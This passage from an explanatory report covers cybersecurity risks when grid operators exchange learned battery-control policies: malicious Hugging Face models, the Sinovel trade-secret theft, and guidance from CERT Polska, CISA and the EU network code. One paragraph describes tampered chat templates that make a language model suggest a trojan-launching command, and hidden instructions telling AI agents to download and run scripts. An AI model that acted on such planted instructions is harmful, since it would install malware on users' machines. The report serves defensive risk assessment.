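In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that gave an outsider remote access to the computer of anyone who ran them. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report, but Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimates from screenshots that they had been there for more than eight months. They may have been a test by other researchers, since whoever uploaded them did not imitate a popular model or otherwise try to attract users.

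In May 2026, attackers copied the description of an OpenAI model called Privacy Filter and published a malicious repository under a similar name (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The instructions told users to run an accompanying script, which installed a program that stole passwords. The page showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the attackers had almost certainly inflated that number, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Checking the format of the model's parameters would not have protected users, because the malicious code was in the script.

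Another case, from November 2026, involved a data-based format. The Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that a security researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones. Two contained language models with a malicious program attached to the end of the file. Loading the model did not run the program, but the attackers had changed the template that structures the conversation so that the model began its answers by suggesting a command that would start the program. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

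A battery policy outputs a charging rate, so its output can't include an instruction to run a command. The 18,000-byte check would also have rejected the attached program, which was more than 600 times as large as the policy. The attack on AI agents is more relevant to an operator that uses a language model to fetch, test or install its partners' policies. Text in a description or settings file could then mislead the agent, even if the policy were sound.

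The timing of the attack also matters to partners who trust each other. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by the Hong Kong journalist 黃, reports that the attackers first published clean models, let people download them, and changed the templates only on 26 November. Testing only the first policy that B sends would not protect A from such a change. A could record a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) of each version it has tested, and set its systems to reject any file that doesn't match one.

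It is hard to say how common malicious models are, because the counts measure different things. By April 2025, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* had recorded 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI, which sells a scanner, treats any ability to run code as suspicious, whatever its purpose, so the total includes an unknown number of harmless models. Düzgün's five cases amount to about one repository in 650,000, but the scan appears to have focused mainly on one format for language models and may have missed attacks in other formats.

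TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports 3,501 pages, most created in late November 2026. These pages sent visitors to malware on other websites and did not rely on dangerous model files. None of these numbers is an estimate of the chance that a known partner would send a malicious policy. That chance depends mostly on the partner's honesty and how well it protects its own computers.

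### The theft of American Superconductor's turbine software

A partner may also want the control software itself. American Superconductor (now AMSC) developed software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer, had contracted to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who headed an automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and bring AMSC's technology. On 7 March 2011, Karabasevic secretly downloaded source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. Sinovel compiled software from the code and installed it in turbines, including several in Massachusetts, without paying AMSC what it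 owed and had promised. In January 2018, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy to commit trade secret theft, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud.

The court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. AMSC also lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the maximum. Seven years after the theft, Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the court found. An operator whose policy is stolen may not recover its losses in court.

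The software stolen from AMSC was conventional source code, which engineers write as readable rules. A thief can find the rule for a particular fault, change a threshold and recompile the program. Sinovel adapted the code, according to criminal charges quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*. In October 2011, seven months after the download, a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts, received software compiled from the modified code.

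A learned policy is easier to use unchanged but harder to adapt. A thief who knew which readings it needed, in what order and units, could run A's policy immediately. But its 4,500 parameters contain no readable rule for a transformer failure, so the thief would have to retrain the policy to change how it responds to one. A policy trained on A's suburb might also perform poorly on another grid, whereas Sinovel used the turbine software on the kind of equipment it was written for. However, a policy can reveal information about A's grid and customers, and an observer may be able to copy it from its behaviour without taking a file.

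Theft of a policy would also be harder to prove than theft of source code. Code contains names, comments and mistakes that experts can compare line by line. Brief retraining could change every parameter in a stolen policy, and two honest operators with similar batteries might train policies that behave alike. A watermark could help only if it survived the retraining. In the Sinovel case, prosecutors also had evidence of the download and help from the American companies that had built the Massachusetts turbines.

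### What a smaller message changes

An operator that receives 24 hourly prices instead of a policy has no model file to open, which removes the risk of malicious code in one. The prices take up 96 bytes, and a program can check each one against a sensible range. Requiring a fixed layout for policy files also removes most of the risk of malicious code, but it doesn't rule out backdoors in the parameters, as exchanging prices does.

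Smaller messages also leave less for a thief to take, which matters more as the number of holders grows. This advantage shrinks the longer an intruder stays. At the large Polish plant, the first and last signs of intrusion were about nine months apart. Someone who watched hourly prices and A's responses for that long would collect more than 6,000 pairs to use in estimating A's costs.

The danger from passwords and network connections does not depend on what the operators send each other. Each of the five steps from the wind farm to the second plant would have worked even if the farm had sent its distribution operator only one number a day. Smaller messages would not stop an insider either. Karabasevic took the code from AMSC's own system, and one of A's engineers could take its policy the same way even if A sent B only prices.

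However, a small message can be transferred without a cable or mobile network joining the two companies' computers. An engineer could read 24 prices, compare them with yesterday's and type them into A's system by hand. That would be impractical for 30 rounds of federated training, which involve 135,000 parameters from each participant. Mistyped numbers and deceptive messages would remain possible, but an intruder in B's systems would have no direct path to A. Operators get this benefit only if they remove the permanent link that would have carried the policy, because sending prices over that link instead does not make it safer.

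### What official guidance asks for

CERT Polska advises companies to treat a private mobile network as untrusted. If a company can neither influence the network's configuration nor verify its security, it should trust the network no more than the public internet. The network's manager should normally prevent connected sites from contacting each other. Each site should allow only the connections it needs, replace default passwords, keep administration pages off the shared network, and include the network in its security tests.

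CERT Polska also recommends monitoring traffic for unusual activity, which is easier to spot when messages are small and regular. If A expects 96 bytes from B at 6 p.m. each day, a long session at 3 a.m. would stand out. In federated training, large transfers at irregular times might be normal, so an intruder would be harder to detect.

The December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology focus more on the system that receives the model. CISA and its partner agencies ask operators to find out where the models in a supplier's product come from and where they run, and to keep the power to disable AI features. They also want suppliers to give notice if they discover their AI may act wrongly. A could write similar terms into its agreement with B, which is in effect A's supplier once A installs B's policy.

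CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Nobody at A could sensibly approve a battery decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, but an engineer could approve each new policy and set the power limits within which it acts. CISA also wants operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system fails. A's fallback could be a simple timer that charges the battery at night and discharges it in the evening. The timer would cost more to run than the learned policy, but problems at B would not affect it.

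CISA lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and descriptions of control logic among the data most worth protecting, because they remain useful to attackers for a long time. The attackers in the Polish incident looked for similar material, downloading files and emails about control systems and network modernisation from cloud accounts. A and B should therefore keep such documents out of any folder they share to exchange policies, even if the documents would help B's engineers understand A's controller.

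In the European Union, some of these duties are law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024) sets cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows. It took effect on 13 June 2024 and contains minimum and advanced requirements, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)* by the Austrian grid operator APG. Companies covered by the regulation must assess their risks, manage information security, report incidents and control risks from suppliers, according to Europex's *Network Code on Cybersecurity for Cross-Border Electricity Flows*.

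Industrial News' *The EU's new cybersecurity network code unpacked* reports that the code requires companies with a critical impact to hold a cybersecurity exercise every three years. An exercise could usefully test what happens when a trusted partner sends a harmful policy or loses control of its exchange server. The code also requires transmission operators to write non-binding recommendations for buying digital products and services.

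The code might not bind A and B. According to Enlit World's *Europe’s network code on cybersecurity published*, it concerns distribution grids as well as transmission grids, but national authorities decide which companies affect cross-border flows enough to fall under it. Two local operators with one battery each could easily fall below the threshold. Impact is a sensible way to decide where to spend money on security, but the wind farm in Poland mattered to the attackers mainly because of what its router could reach, not because of its output.
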